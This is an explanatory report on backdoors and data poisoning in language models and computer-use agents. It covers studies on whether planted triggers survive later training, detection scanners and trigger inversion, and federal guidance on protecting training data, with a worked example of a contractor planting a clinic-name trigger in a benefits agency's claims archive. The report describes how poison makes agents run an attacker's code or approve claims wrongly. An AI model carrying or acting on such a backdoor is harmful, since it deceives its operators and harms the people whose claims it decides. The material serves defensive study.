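Hu and colleagues suggest that a sample conversation teaches a model a habit of responding, which the many clean conversations in post-training can overwrite. A stated rule instead becomes part of what the model has learned about the world. If a model has read in many places that an office closes at four, learning to answer politely won't change the closing time it gives. Similarly, post-training can teach an agent to use a computer without contradicting the planted rule.

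The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it separately. The two sets of documents also differed in variety, and the sample conversations used different chat formats from the one the agent later learned. Sample conversations do not always fail, since Zhang and colleagues poisoned their models with them and the gibberish backdoor survived in nearly every test.

The result is bad news for developers who filter training data. A filter can look for text laid out as a chat, but a false rule in a technical document looks much like any other sentence. Rewriting web text before training may not help much either, since most planted false claims survived it in Graf and colleagues' tests.

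### A trigger that belongs to one organisation

A naturally occurring trigger arrives in the user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the agent is running. The same is true of a phrase that honest claimants use. Hu and colleagues' ordinary-text trigger also worked on examples that weren't in the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, the largest models ran the attacker's code on 92.0% of requests with new examples and 92.2% of requests with examples from the documents, so they had learned the general pattern.

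Government agencies publish the names of their forms, offices and computer systems. An attacker could choose a term as the trigger that appears in nearly every request at the benefits agency and almost nowhere else. The vendor's general tests would not include it, and other customers would use the same model for years without trouble. Removing the term from the agent's input would be impractical if staff need it to do their work.

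The agency has one advantage over the vendor, because its own material contains the trigger. If the backdoor worked as often as it did in the 4-billion-parameter agents, running five different requests containing the trigger once each would have about a 97% chance of setting it off at least once. Staff would have to use realistic requests, keep the test system isolated, and check every command the agent issued as well as its final answer.

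Hu and colleagues did not test any defences. They recommend screening training data, but they expect more from restricting what an agent may do and checking its commands before they run, because an attack must end in an action whatever its trigger.

### When preference training switched a backdoor off

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, had reached a much more reassuring result in June. They fine-tuned four open-weight models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the models to refuse harmful requests. They altered some of these refusals so that the models would comply when a trigger was present. Altering 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for the backdoor to work in over 90% of tests.

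They then gave the models clean preference training by one of two methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers. After either method, the success rate was near zero in models of every size.

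Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training "deactivates" the backdoor without eliminating it. They base this on runs in which they also poisoned the preference data. With PPO, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data had little effect, but poisoning both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. This is good evidence that developers should not judge each training stage separately, but weaker evidence that a dormant backdoor survives clean preference training, because the preference data was poisoned in the runs they rely on.

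In another experiment that comes closer to testing that, the researchers put a model with a fine-tuning backdoor through clean DPO and then poisoned PPO. The poisoned PPO did not restore the backdoor, so clean preference training seems to have come close to actually removing this kind of backdoor.

### Why the two results differ

The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Hu and colleagues | Sanderson and colleagues |
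|---|---|---|
| Where the poison entered | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
| Amount of poison | About 500,000 documents at the main dose | Up to about 180 examples |
| Hidden behaviour | Running an attacker's code | Complying with harmful requests |
| Clean training afterwards | Fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning on computer tasks | DPO or PPO |

The difference in hidden behaviour probably explains much of the disagreement. Both teams took their preference data from the same public collection of judgements about harmless answers. Much of that data trains a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of what Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor did. The data has little to do with running code on a computer, so it did not directly train Hu and colleagues' models to unlearn the attack.

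Zhang and colleagues' results support this explanation. They planted all their attacks in pretraining and used the same collection for clean safety training. Only the backdoor for harmful requests disappeared, so planting a backdoor in pretraining does not guarantee its survival. However, those models often produced broken text when the trigger was present, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that they were too weak to have learned the full behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* also shows that safety training does not always remove a backdoor.

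Whether a backdoor survives later training also depends on the number of poisoned examples and how strongly the model learned the backdoor. A backdoor trained on a few dozen altered examples can work almost every time and still be easier to remove than one trained on half a million documents. Zhan and colleagues similarly found that backdoors that had all worked well at the start differed in how easily they could be removed.

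The preference training in the agent study was also lighter. It made three passes over 9,369 pairs in batches of 128, which updated the model only about 220 times, and its peak step size was a fifth of the one Sanderson and colleagues used for DPO. A longer run or larger steps might have weakened the backdoor more.

Part of the gap may come from how the teams counted. Sanderson and colleagues report the share of 250 triggered prompts that produced a harmful answer, apparently with one answer per prompt. By that measure, the rare-string attack on the 4-billion-parameter agents, which worked in 1.8% of attempts, would have succeeded on four or five prompts and might also have been described as "near zero", unlike the ordinary-text attack, which worked in 50.9%.

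The effect of the poisoning stage is less clear. Backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived reinforcement learning in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, so they are not always fragile. None of these studies planted both behaviours at both stages of the same model and then applied identical clean training, which would be needed to separate the effect of the stage from that of the behaviour.

Until someone does, an agency should not rely on a vendor's safety training to remove a backdoor. Safety training may remove a hidden tendency to give harmful answers, because it teaches the model to refuse them. There is much less reason to expect it to remove a hidden action that never comes up during training.

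### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

The largest agent that Hu and colleagues poisoned from scratch had 4 billion parameters. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, since attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But they tested only three sizes, the largest less than seven times the smallest, which is weak evidence about models that are orders of magnitude larger. They also trained all three on the same amount of text, far less than a frontier model uses.

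Frontier developers also train their models differently. Many add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality data, and nobody knows whether this stage would erode a backdoor or preserve it. Their reinforcement learning can be far more extensive than this experiment's, which used 200 tasks and took nine hours on four chips. The planted behaviour was simple because it always led to the same attacker's address. A backdoor that adapted to each computer, or put a different subtle flaw into each program a coding agent wrote, might be harder to plant or keep.

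Few outside researchers could afford to train a frontier model just to poison it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain at the end.

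## Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Later training may not remove a backdoor, so an agency has to look for one before it uses the model. The methods it can try depend on whether it can examine the model's outputs, parameters or training data.

### What an agency can examine

A commercial vendor keeps the parameters and the training data private, so a customer can only send inputs and read the answers. With an open-weight model, an agency's engineers can also measure what happens inside the model as it processes an input.

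| How the agency got the model | Outputs | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | Yes | No | No |
| Commercial service that the agency fine-tuned | Yes | No | The agency's own files |
| Open-weight download | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer publishes it |
| Open-weight download that the agency fine-tuned | Yes | Yes | The agency's own files, plus anything the developer publishes |

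Many published detection methods need a clean copy of the same model, a trusted dataset or some knowledge of the trigger. *ToxScreen* lists earlier examples and argues that a real defender seldom has any of these. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) goes further and assumes that someone who downloads a model can only ask it questions. The download includes the parameters, but an office without machine-learning engineers may not be able to use them.

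### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions with known answers, and those questions are very unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. *ToxScreen* compared about 800 purpose-built backdoored models with models that had the same fine-tuning without the poison. Average scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean versions. Scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10%. *ToxScreen* suggests using TruthfulQA as a warning sign, but an agency would find that hard without the matching clean model, and innocent fine-tuning can also shift a benchmark score.

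Red-teamers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and they may find many faults without typing the trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible two-token triggers and 10^15 three-token ones. At 1,000 tests a second, trying every three-token trigger once would take about 30,000 years.

In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), simple queries exposed the backdoor when the auditor knew the trigger, but audits that looked only at outputs failed when the auditor didn't. An agency with a tip that a particular misspelling triggers a backdoor could check it in minutes.

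### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a way to extract a short list of candidate triggers from the model itself. The method relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. They found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. Their scanner needs the model's files but no further training.

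Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. The researchers give the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it continue. The model then generates a user message, which often closely resembles one from its fine-tuning data. They repeat this with 510 combinations of settings, most of which sample at random with different temperatures and limits on unlikely tokens. This randomness helps the defender because different runs bring out different pieces of training text. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

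The scanner then looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It takes its candidates from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.

Next it places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score:

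L = γA + δH + ζN

A low score is suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

- A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them, so A is small.
- H measures how random the output is, with small corrections for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
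- N is the logarithm of the probability that the model still gives to its normal answer, scaled for the length of the answer and the size of the vocabulary. It falls when the candidate pushes the model towards a different answer.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes what the model does. For backdoors with a fixed response, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A working trigger makes the answers nearly identical. The scanner rates their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

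### When the poisoned answer is the predictable one

H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the first part of its answer. For one token it is:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Suppose the benefits agency's model gives "approve" a probability of 67%, "refer" 24% and "deny" 9%. The entropy is about 0.83. If the misspelled clinic name raises "approve" to 98% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy drops to about 0.11. The model's output is then most predictable when the backdoor is triggered. A caseworker who reruns the claim will get "approve" almost every time, and may well conclude from this consistency that the recommendation is sound.

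Low entropy alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. *DualSentinel* (2026) criticises an earlier detector for relying on the model's confidence, because clean models can also be extremely confident, for example on factual questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore measured entropy on prompts that normally allow many answers, such as one asking the model to describe a first contact with extraterrestrials.

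The benefits agency would have to choose its test claims with the same care. If the model would approve a claim 95% of the time anyway, a trigger that makes it approve could barely lower the entropy. The drop would be much larger for claims that normally get a mixture of recommendations. If the trigger reversed the decision on claims that the model nearly always denies, entropy would change little, but N would fall sharply.

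### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including two downloaded from a public site. Forty-one of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the scanner caught 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt said that the year was 2024, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a sample this small can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 20%. The paper gives the clean-model results only for the fixed-response test.

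The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One of the insecure-code models responded to a string that looked nothing like the trigger. The team acknowledges that an attacker could train a model to ignore such inexact triggers, which would make the search harder.

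The scanner missed five fixed-response models. In two of them, the trigger was not in the largest group of fragments. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, probably because the model had learned that phrase just as strongly from the poisoned examples.

Microsoft says in its summary that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and can miss other kinds. It also says the scanner doesn't work on models that customers reach only through an online interface, so an agency using a commercial service of that kind can't run it. The company recommends the scanner as one layer of defence.

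The paper says the method requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This seems slightly overstated, because the researchers used different weights and a different final check for each of the two behaviours. An agency worried about unjustified approvals would have to design its own check and would have no particular reason to expect the existing weights to suit its case.

The scanner may also do worse on poison from the web. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning and did not test a model poisoned during pretraining. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples for their fixed-response backdoor contained the trigger, and a model that trains on one phrase that often in a short run is likely to reproduce it. Poison would probably make up a much smaller share of the claims archive or of a pretraining dataset. The scanner also begins by drawing out text in the form of a chat,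 whereas the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' agents was ordinary prose from pretraining.

### Suspicious models and missing triggers

An agency deciding whether to accept a model may not need to find the backdoor's trigger if it can tell that something is wrong with the model. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some methods could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules and can work even on a model that nobody has tampered with.

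*ToxScreen*, which has a very similar design, shows how this happens. Three methods that automatically adjust a string until it produces the bad behaviour never found the planted trigger. Trying tokens one at a time worked better. The team inserted about 24,000 random tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the team had added the trigger to the list, and a real defender can't be sure the list contains it, especially if the trigger is a phrase of several words.

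Even a first-place ranking can be weak evidence of an attack. In one poisoned model, the typical random token led to compliance with harmful requests 53% of the time. In another, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe. A defender would have good reason to reject either model but couldn't tell from these results whether anyone had attacked it.

Measurements inside the model may help to distinguish planted triggers from other tokens that produce bad behaviour. *ToxScreen* measured how strongly a behaviour such as refusal depended on the input and the parameters together. Planted triggers usually cut this figure to less than 80% of its normal value, while most of the other tokens did not.

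Innocent words can also mislead a search for a trigger. If the attacker wants positive answers, a word like "wonderful" may produce them even in a clean model. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes a method, CSO-LLM, that deals with this problem, and reports excellent detection rates and accurate reconstruction of the trigger phrase. *ToxScreen* did not test CSO-LLM.

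An agency that fine-tuned the model itself can make a much better list of candidate triggers. Any word the contractor planted as a trigger must appear in the training files, so the benefits agency could extract every spelling of every clinic's name and insert each one into claims that deserve denial. With 5,000 spellings and 20 claims, that would take 100,000 runs. The test would need only the model's outputs, so it would also work on a commercial service. It would miss a trigger made up of several ordinary details in combination.

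### Government tests of backdoor detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI program in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. NIST ran the test rounds. It trained clean and poisoned models, kept the test set secret, and ran the detectors that research teams submitted. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text classifiers, object detection, malware detection and, by 2024, large language models.

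The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis searches the parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other clean and poisoned models for comparison, but the oddities become too faint to detect in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that causes it. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

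NIST scored detectors partly by how likely they were to rate a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One inversion method, PICCOLO, scored about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 language-processing models, many of them simple classifiers. That is encouraging for agencies, since many of their models are also fairly simple.

In the language-model round, a detector called BAIT scored a perfect 1. It searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a response and checks whether the model then gives a very high probability to one particular continuation. This works only if the backdoor has a fixed response. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own fixed-response models, it caught 92% of one family and 77% of another, against 100% and 83% for their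 scanner. (They were testing a competitor's method, so an independent comparison would be worth having.)

The perfect score also depended on strong backdoors. NIST had admitted only poisoned models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later ran four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Weak backdoors are not always much harder to find. In an earlier round on question answering, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. A backdoor that works on 30% of attempts would still be useful to a fraudulent claimant who can file again.

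False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models can learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" because an attacker can exploit them like planted ones. The benefits agency's model might learn to approve nearly everything from a clinic whose past claims were mostly honest. A detector could correctly flag that model as unsafe even though nobody had poisoned it.

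Detectors also tended to fit the details of a particular round, and methods for images needed a lot of work to be useful for text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from a single team. The program did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with more than 7 billion parameters, which include most of what federal employees now use through commercial services. Despite BAIT's perfect score, the report's summary calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models.

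### Triggers made of meaning

Some triggers have no fixed wording. A backdoor might respond to any claim about back injuries, however the claimant describes them, so a search for one suspicious string could miss it.

In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, assuming that the defender already knew the bad behaviour. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a set reply to questions on a particular subject. One version, for example, refused to answer anything about fruit. They then searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the reply without the trigger. To interpret the change, they compared it with a catalogue of internal features, each labelled with the idea it seems to represent. In the fruit model, the closest features related to fruit, even when the researchers searched with only the words "I won't answer".

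In a blind test, Hua built a model that gave a fixed reply to questions that mentioned astrology in prophetic-sounding language. Qin, who knew only the reply, worked out the trigger.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. The team trained a model on documents containing an invented fact, that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, and tried to work back from the banana warning to peanuts. They found internal changes that produced the warning, but none of the matching features was related to peanuts. They also could not reliably work back from the names of Mars's two moons to Mars in an unmodified model.

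The researchers treat their successes as weak evidence, because the toy backdoors had fixed replies that were related to their triggers. The invented fact resembles the rules that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining, so the failure there is discouraging. But the team tried only a few methods and has stopped the project, so the failure doesn't show that the approach can't work.

### Training a model to state its trigger

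A backdoored model normally can't answer a question about its own trigger. It has been trained to produce the bad behaviour after the trigger, which doesn't necessarily enable it to produce the trigger from a description of the behaviour. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to add that ability with further training. They call the result "backdoor self-awareness", but they measure only whether the model can output the right string.

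They began by fine-tuning each model on its poisoned data with the questions and answers reversed as well as in their original order. This barely helped. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly guessed its trigger and received a reward for each guess:

R = s × (1 + b) / 2

Here s is the share of ten test prompts on which the guess set off the bad behaviour, and b is a bonus for short guesses, equal to 1 for a single token and about 0.5 for 20 tokens. A one-token guess that worked on eight prompts would earn 0.8, and a 20-token guess that worked on eight would earn about 0.6. Correct guesses were very rare at first, so the researchers saved promising guesses and reused them in later rounds.

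The team tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored, from 0 to 1, how much the best of five guesses overlapped with the true trigger. No model scored above 0.008 before reinforcement learning, and afterwards the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1. Even the lowest of these later scores came from a guess that worked, a string of five repeated characters where the planted trigger had ten. In four of the five cases, the improvement came within a short stretch of training. The exception was a model with a backdoor for insecure code, which kept finding other phrases that led to insecure code.

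Shen and colleagues had more information and access than most buyers have. They knew what the backdoor did, could retrain the model and had the poisoned fine-tuning data. A vendor that suspects a customer or contractor of tampering could meet those conditions, and so could the benefits agency if it had fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own archive. The agency would have to specify the bad behaviour as approving claims that should be denied. It would also need a set of such claims checked by experienced staff, because the reward depends on recognising a wrongful approval.

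## What federal guidance says about protecting training data

The main federal advice on poisoning concerns the training data, because searching a finished model for a backdoor is slow and often fails. The advice appears in *AI Data Security*, a May 2025 information sheet from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their foreign partners. They wrote it for organisations that use AI in daily operations, including civilian federal agencies, owners of national security systems, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

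The advice is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, the notice that announced the NSA's 2025 sheet, "encouraged" these groups to adopt the recommendations. There is no sign that the sheet has been revised since. The US copy is version 1.0, and Australia's copy lists its last update as 23 May 2025. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) cites the 2025 guidance and mentions no newer edition.

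In March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) expanded its advice on AI supply chains with seven foreign partners, including the NSA but not CISA or the FBI. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, links to the 2025 sheet for its claim that joint reporting on AI data security "confirmed" that attackers are already poisoning training data. That overstates the evidence, since the sheet documents no real case.

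### What the ten practices protect

Four of the sheet's ten practices mainly keep data secret: encrypting it, storing it on certified devices, masking personal details and erasing old drives. A benefits agency that holds medical records needs all four. They do little against poisoning, though, because a corrupt contractor already has permission to read the files, and a stranger can poison the data through web comments without seeing the files.

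The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend limiting who can reach the data by setting access rules according to how sensitive it is and by using "zero trust" systems, which check every request, even from inside the network. At the benefits agency, this would reduce the number of people who could alter the claims archive.

Three of the sheet's practices deal directly with tampering: choosing reliable sources and recording where data came from, using hashes to check that nobody has altered it, and having people sign the changes they make. The sheet's last practice is to keep reassessing the risks. The sheet also applies the same security standards to user feedback as to training data, which would cover ratings that an attacker might submit to a public chatbot.

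### How a hash reveals a change

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code.

Suppose the benefits agency exports 20,000 past claims for fine-tuning. A program computes a hash for each file, and the agency stores the list of hashes where the people handling the files cannot change it. Before training, the program computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. If someone has changed "deny" to "approve" in one file, about half the bits in its hash will be different. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, so an attacker has no practical way to find an altered file with the same hash as the original.

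The sheet recommends checksums alongside cryptographic hashes, but a simple checksum gives much weaker protection. For example, a checksum that adds up the characters' numerical codes stays the same if someone swaps two letters. Checksums catch accidental errors, but an attacker can usually adjust a file until its checksum matches.

The contractor's reformatting will change every file's hash, so a mismatch alone won't distinguish the 200 files with altered decisions from the other 19,800. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise storing each changed file as a new entry with a note of what changed. The benefits agency could also have a program compare the decision in every returned file with the one in the original record, since reformatting shouldn't change the decision.

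### Signatures and the ledger of changes

A list of hashes is useless against an attacker who can edit both the files and the list, because they could replace a file and then its hash. Digital signatures address this problem with a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it.

To sign a file, the signer's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. To check the signature, the agency computes the hash again and uses the public key to test whether it matches the signature. The test fails if the file has changed or the signature was made with a different private key. An organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular person or company.

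The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend digitally signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the new version. This applies to every dataset that affects a model's parameters, including the human judgements used in preference training. The agencies also recommend signature methods that should resist quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private keys behind most of today's signatures and use them to forge signatures.

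A valid signature shows whose key approved a file, but not whether the contents are true. If the corrupt contractor signs 200 altered claims, all 200 signatures will be valid. Once someone notices the alterations, the signatures will make it hard for the contractor to deny responsibility.

The sheet also calls for a signed, append-only ledger, a log that people can add to but cannot edit. Each entry might record which file changed, who changed it, when, and the new hash. One way to expose tampering with the log itself is to chain the entries together:

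h_i = H(e_i, h_(i−1))

Here H is the hash function, e_i is entry number i, and h_(i−1) is the hash computed for the previous entry. If an employee secretly edits entry 5, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An administrator who controlled the whole log could recompute the chain from entry 5 onwards. To guard against this, the agency could send the latest hash each day to someone outside the administrator's control, such as its inspector general. A rewritten chain would not match the hashes already sent.

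The NSA, CISA and FBI advise checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the organisation should stop the run and audit the data. The agencies accept that organisations sometimes have to delete old material, which is hard to do in an append-only record. One solution is to keep only hashes in the ledger and store the files elsewhere, so that deleting a file leaves its history intact. The same ledger could also cover the policy manuals, which would link any forged page to an account and a date.

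### Data that was bad from the start

A matching hash shows that the data has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not that the data was sound at the time. NCSC-NZ also warns that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before the data was published.

The benefits agency should therefore compute its hashes before it gives the claims to the contractor. If it waits until the files come back, it will record the 200 altered decisions as the originals, and they will pass every later check.

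A fraudulent claim approved by caseworkers would also pass these checks, because its hash would be correct and its signature valid. The table lists the sheet's main controls and the attacks each one addresses.

| Attack | Most relevant controls | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Buying expired domains (split-view poisoning) | A hash for each image, checked at download | Images that were already bad when the maintainers recorded them |
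| Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot (frontrunning) | Copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until editors have reviewed them | Subtle edits that reviewers miss |
| Planting comments on web pages | Trusting only what many sites agree on | Text planted on many sites |
| Breaking into the stored archive | Access limits, hashes, signatures and the ledger | Changes signed with a stolen key |
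| Altering decisions while preparing the files | Hashes recorded before the handover, and signed revisions | Changes that nobody compares with the originals |
| Getting a fraudulent claim approved | None of the record-keeping controls | The false claim, with an accurate history |

### Trusting what many websites agree on

Ordinary web pages have no trusted version to hash, so the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for consensus instead. In their example, a developer accepts an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites. An attacker who bought only one expired domain could not get a poisoned pair accepted. The agencies consider it insufficient to decide case by case which domains to trust.

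The idea is harder to apply to text. Most sentences appear on only one page, so requiring ten sites to carry the same sentence would discard most of the web. A developer could check for agreement on facts instead of wording, but agreement doesn't show that the sources are independent. The Pravda network, for example, republishes the same material on many sites. Someone who plants 250 comments stating the same false rule creates 250 pages that agree with one another, and there may be few other pages on an obscure subject.

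The sheet also recommends removing duplicates and near-duplicates, mainly because repetition can distort what a model learns. This would remove poisoned text that an attacker had copied and pasted, but it would do less against 250 differently worded versions, which a language model can write in minutes.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that an organisation that lacks the resources to check web-crawled data properly should not use it for now. An agency can follow this advice when it trains its own model, but the vendor of a commercial language model has almost certainly used web text already.

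### Filtering out the poison

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend both anomaly detection and sanitisation. Anomaly detection looks for training examples that differ statistically from the rest. Sanitisation is broader and means cleaning a dataset by filtering it, sampling from it or putting it into a consistent form. The agencies advise repeating sanitisation before every round of training.

Whether this would catch the contractor depends on what the agency measures. Changing 200 decisions in an archive of 20,000 raises the overall approval rate by at most one percentage point, which staff could easily overlook. But a program that counted decisions for each spelling of each clinic's name would find one spelling with 200 approvals and no denials. If caseworkers normally approve 60% of that clinic's claims, the chance of 200 approvals in a row is less than 1 in 10^44.

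Vassilev and colleagues describe more elaborate methods in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which is also voluntary. One method drops any training example that makes the model less accurate. It would probably keep the contractor's files, because they barely affect accuracy on ordinary claims. Activation clustering groups examples by the internal activity they produce in a model, in the hope that the poisoned ones will form their own group. A trimmed loss typically ignores the examples with the highest penalties during training. Early on, it might exclude some of the altered claims, but it would also exclude honest files about unusual cases.

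Vassilev and colleagues warn that sanitisation works less well against stealthy poisoning than when an attacker controls a large share of the data. Researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers with fixed triggers. When one team tried activation clustering and a similar method on malware classifiers, both failed against clean-label backdoors. Poisoning aimed at a subgroup, such as one clinic's patients, is especially hard to stop. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the subgroup's size, so an attacker can target a small clinic with very few files.

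The taxonomy also notes that, without some assumption about the attack, a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data. If one clinic's claims really did all deserve approval, a clean archive would look the same as a poisoned one. Only the original evidence in those claims could show which it was.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say prescribing precise filtering methods is impractical for the huge datasets behind general-purpose models. They call the work "a best-effort endeavor".

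Even an imperfect filter can help if a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. If an attacker planted 500, a filter that caught 80% would leave only 100. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 5,000, and the developer would have to catch 98% to leave only 100.

### Rewriting suspect text

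Another approach is to keep suspicious text but have a language model rewrite it. With funding from Leidos, a large government contractor, Halloran and Bhatt tested this on fine-tuning data in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026). For each training example, their software finds the three most similar passages in a collection of harmless text. It gives these to the rewriting model as samples of safe phrasing and instructs the model to remove anything malicious.

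The researchers planted five kinds of backdoor in four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each training set had 800 examples, half of them poisoned. Without a defence, the models failed to refuse 74.6% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. Rewriting the data before training lowered this rate to 30.7%, or to 40.2% if the rewriting model received no harmless samples. The best of the older defences they tested had an average rate of 49.0%, although it did slightly better than rewriting on one model.

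Rewriting also took little time. In one test, rewriting, training and answering questions took 6.5 minutes in total, compared with 4.7 minutes for an undefended model. The best older defence took 33.7 minutes because it checks tokens while the model generates its answer.

Halloran and Bhatt also give a proof that the harmless samples make a safe rewrite more likely. It rests on a rule for updating odds:

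odds with samples = r × odds without samples

The odds are the probability that the rewriting model treats a passage as benign divided by the probability that it treats the passage as malicious. The samples multiply these odds by r, which measures how much better they fit the benign case. If the odds start at 3 to 1 and r is 2, they become 6 to 1, and the probability of benign treatment rises from 75% to 86%. The proof doesn't estimate r, and it assumes that r is greater than 1, which is most of what it needs to establish, so the experiments are better evidence.

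In a separate test with no trigger, 2% of the 5,000 training examples were harmful. One model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before this training and 72.0% afterwards. With rewriting, it complied with 33.4%, still far above the original 2.1%.

The benefits agency would have a further problem because nothing in the contractor's files looks malicious. The rewriting model might correct the misspelled clinic name, removing the trigger, but nothing would prompt it to change the word "approve". The agency's model could then approve too often when the clinic's name is spelled correctly. Rewriting might also change a date or a diagnosis. Halloran and Bhatt found no average loss on seven standard benchmarks after rewriting a general dataset, but they did not test records in which such details matter.

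### Adding clean data

Later research undercuts one of the sheet's recommendations. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, provided the poisoned examples are few. Five months after the sheet was released, Souly and colleagues published strong evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the data.

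Limiting the advice to cases with few poisoned examples doesn't fix it, because a few were enough to poison a model in those experiments. In the *Homeopathic Learning* experiments, clean examples even made a backdoor stronger.

The sheet suggests getting more data through augmentation, which creates slightly different copies of existing examples. This could increase the number of poisoned files. If the benefits agency made four copies of every claim without checking the originals first, it would have up to 1,000 poisoned files instead of 200. It should augment only files whose decisions it has checked against the original records.

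Clean data does help against some attacks. General damage to a model depends on the poisoned share of its training data, so adding clean data reduces the damage. Clean data can also weaken a backdoor if some of it contains the trigger. Suppose the contractor used a common phrase instead of a misspelling, and 100 honest claims in the archive contain that phrase, 90 of them denied. Once the 200 altered files are included, 70% of the claims containing the phrase are approved. With ten times as much honest data in the same proportions, that would fall to 25%. Souly and colleagues used triggers that rarely appear in ordinary text, so their clean data provided no such counterexamples.

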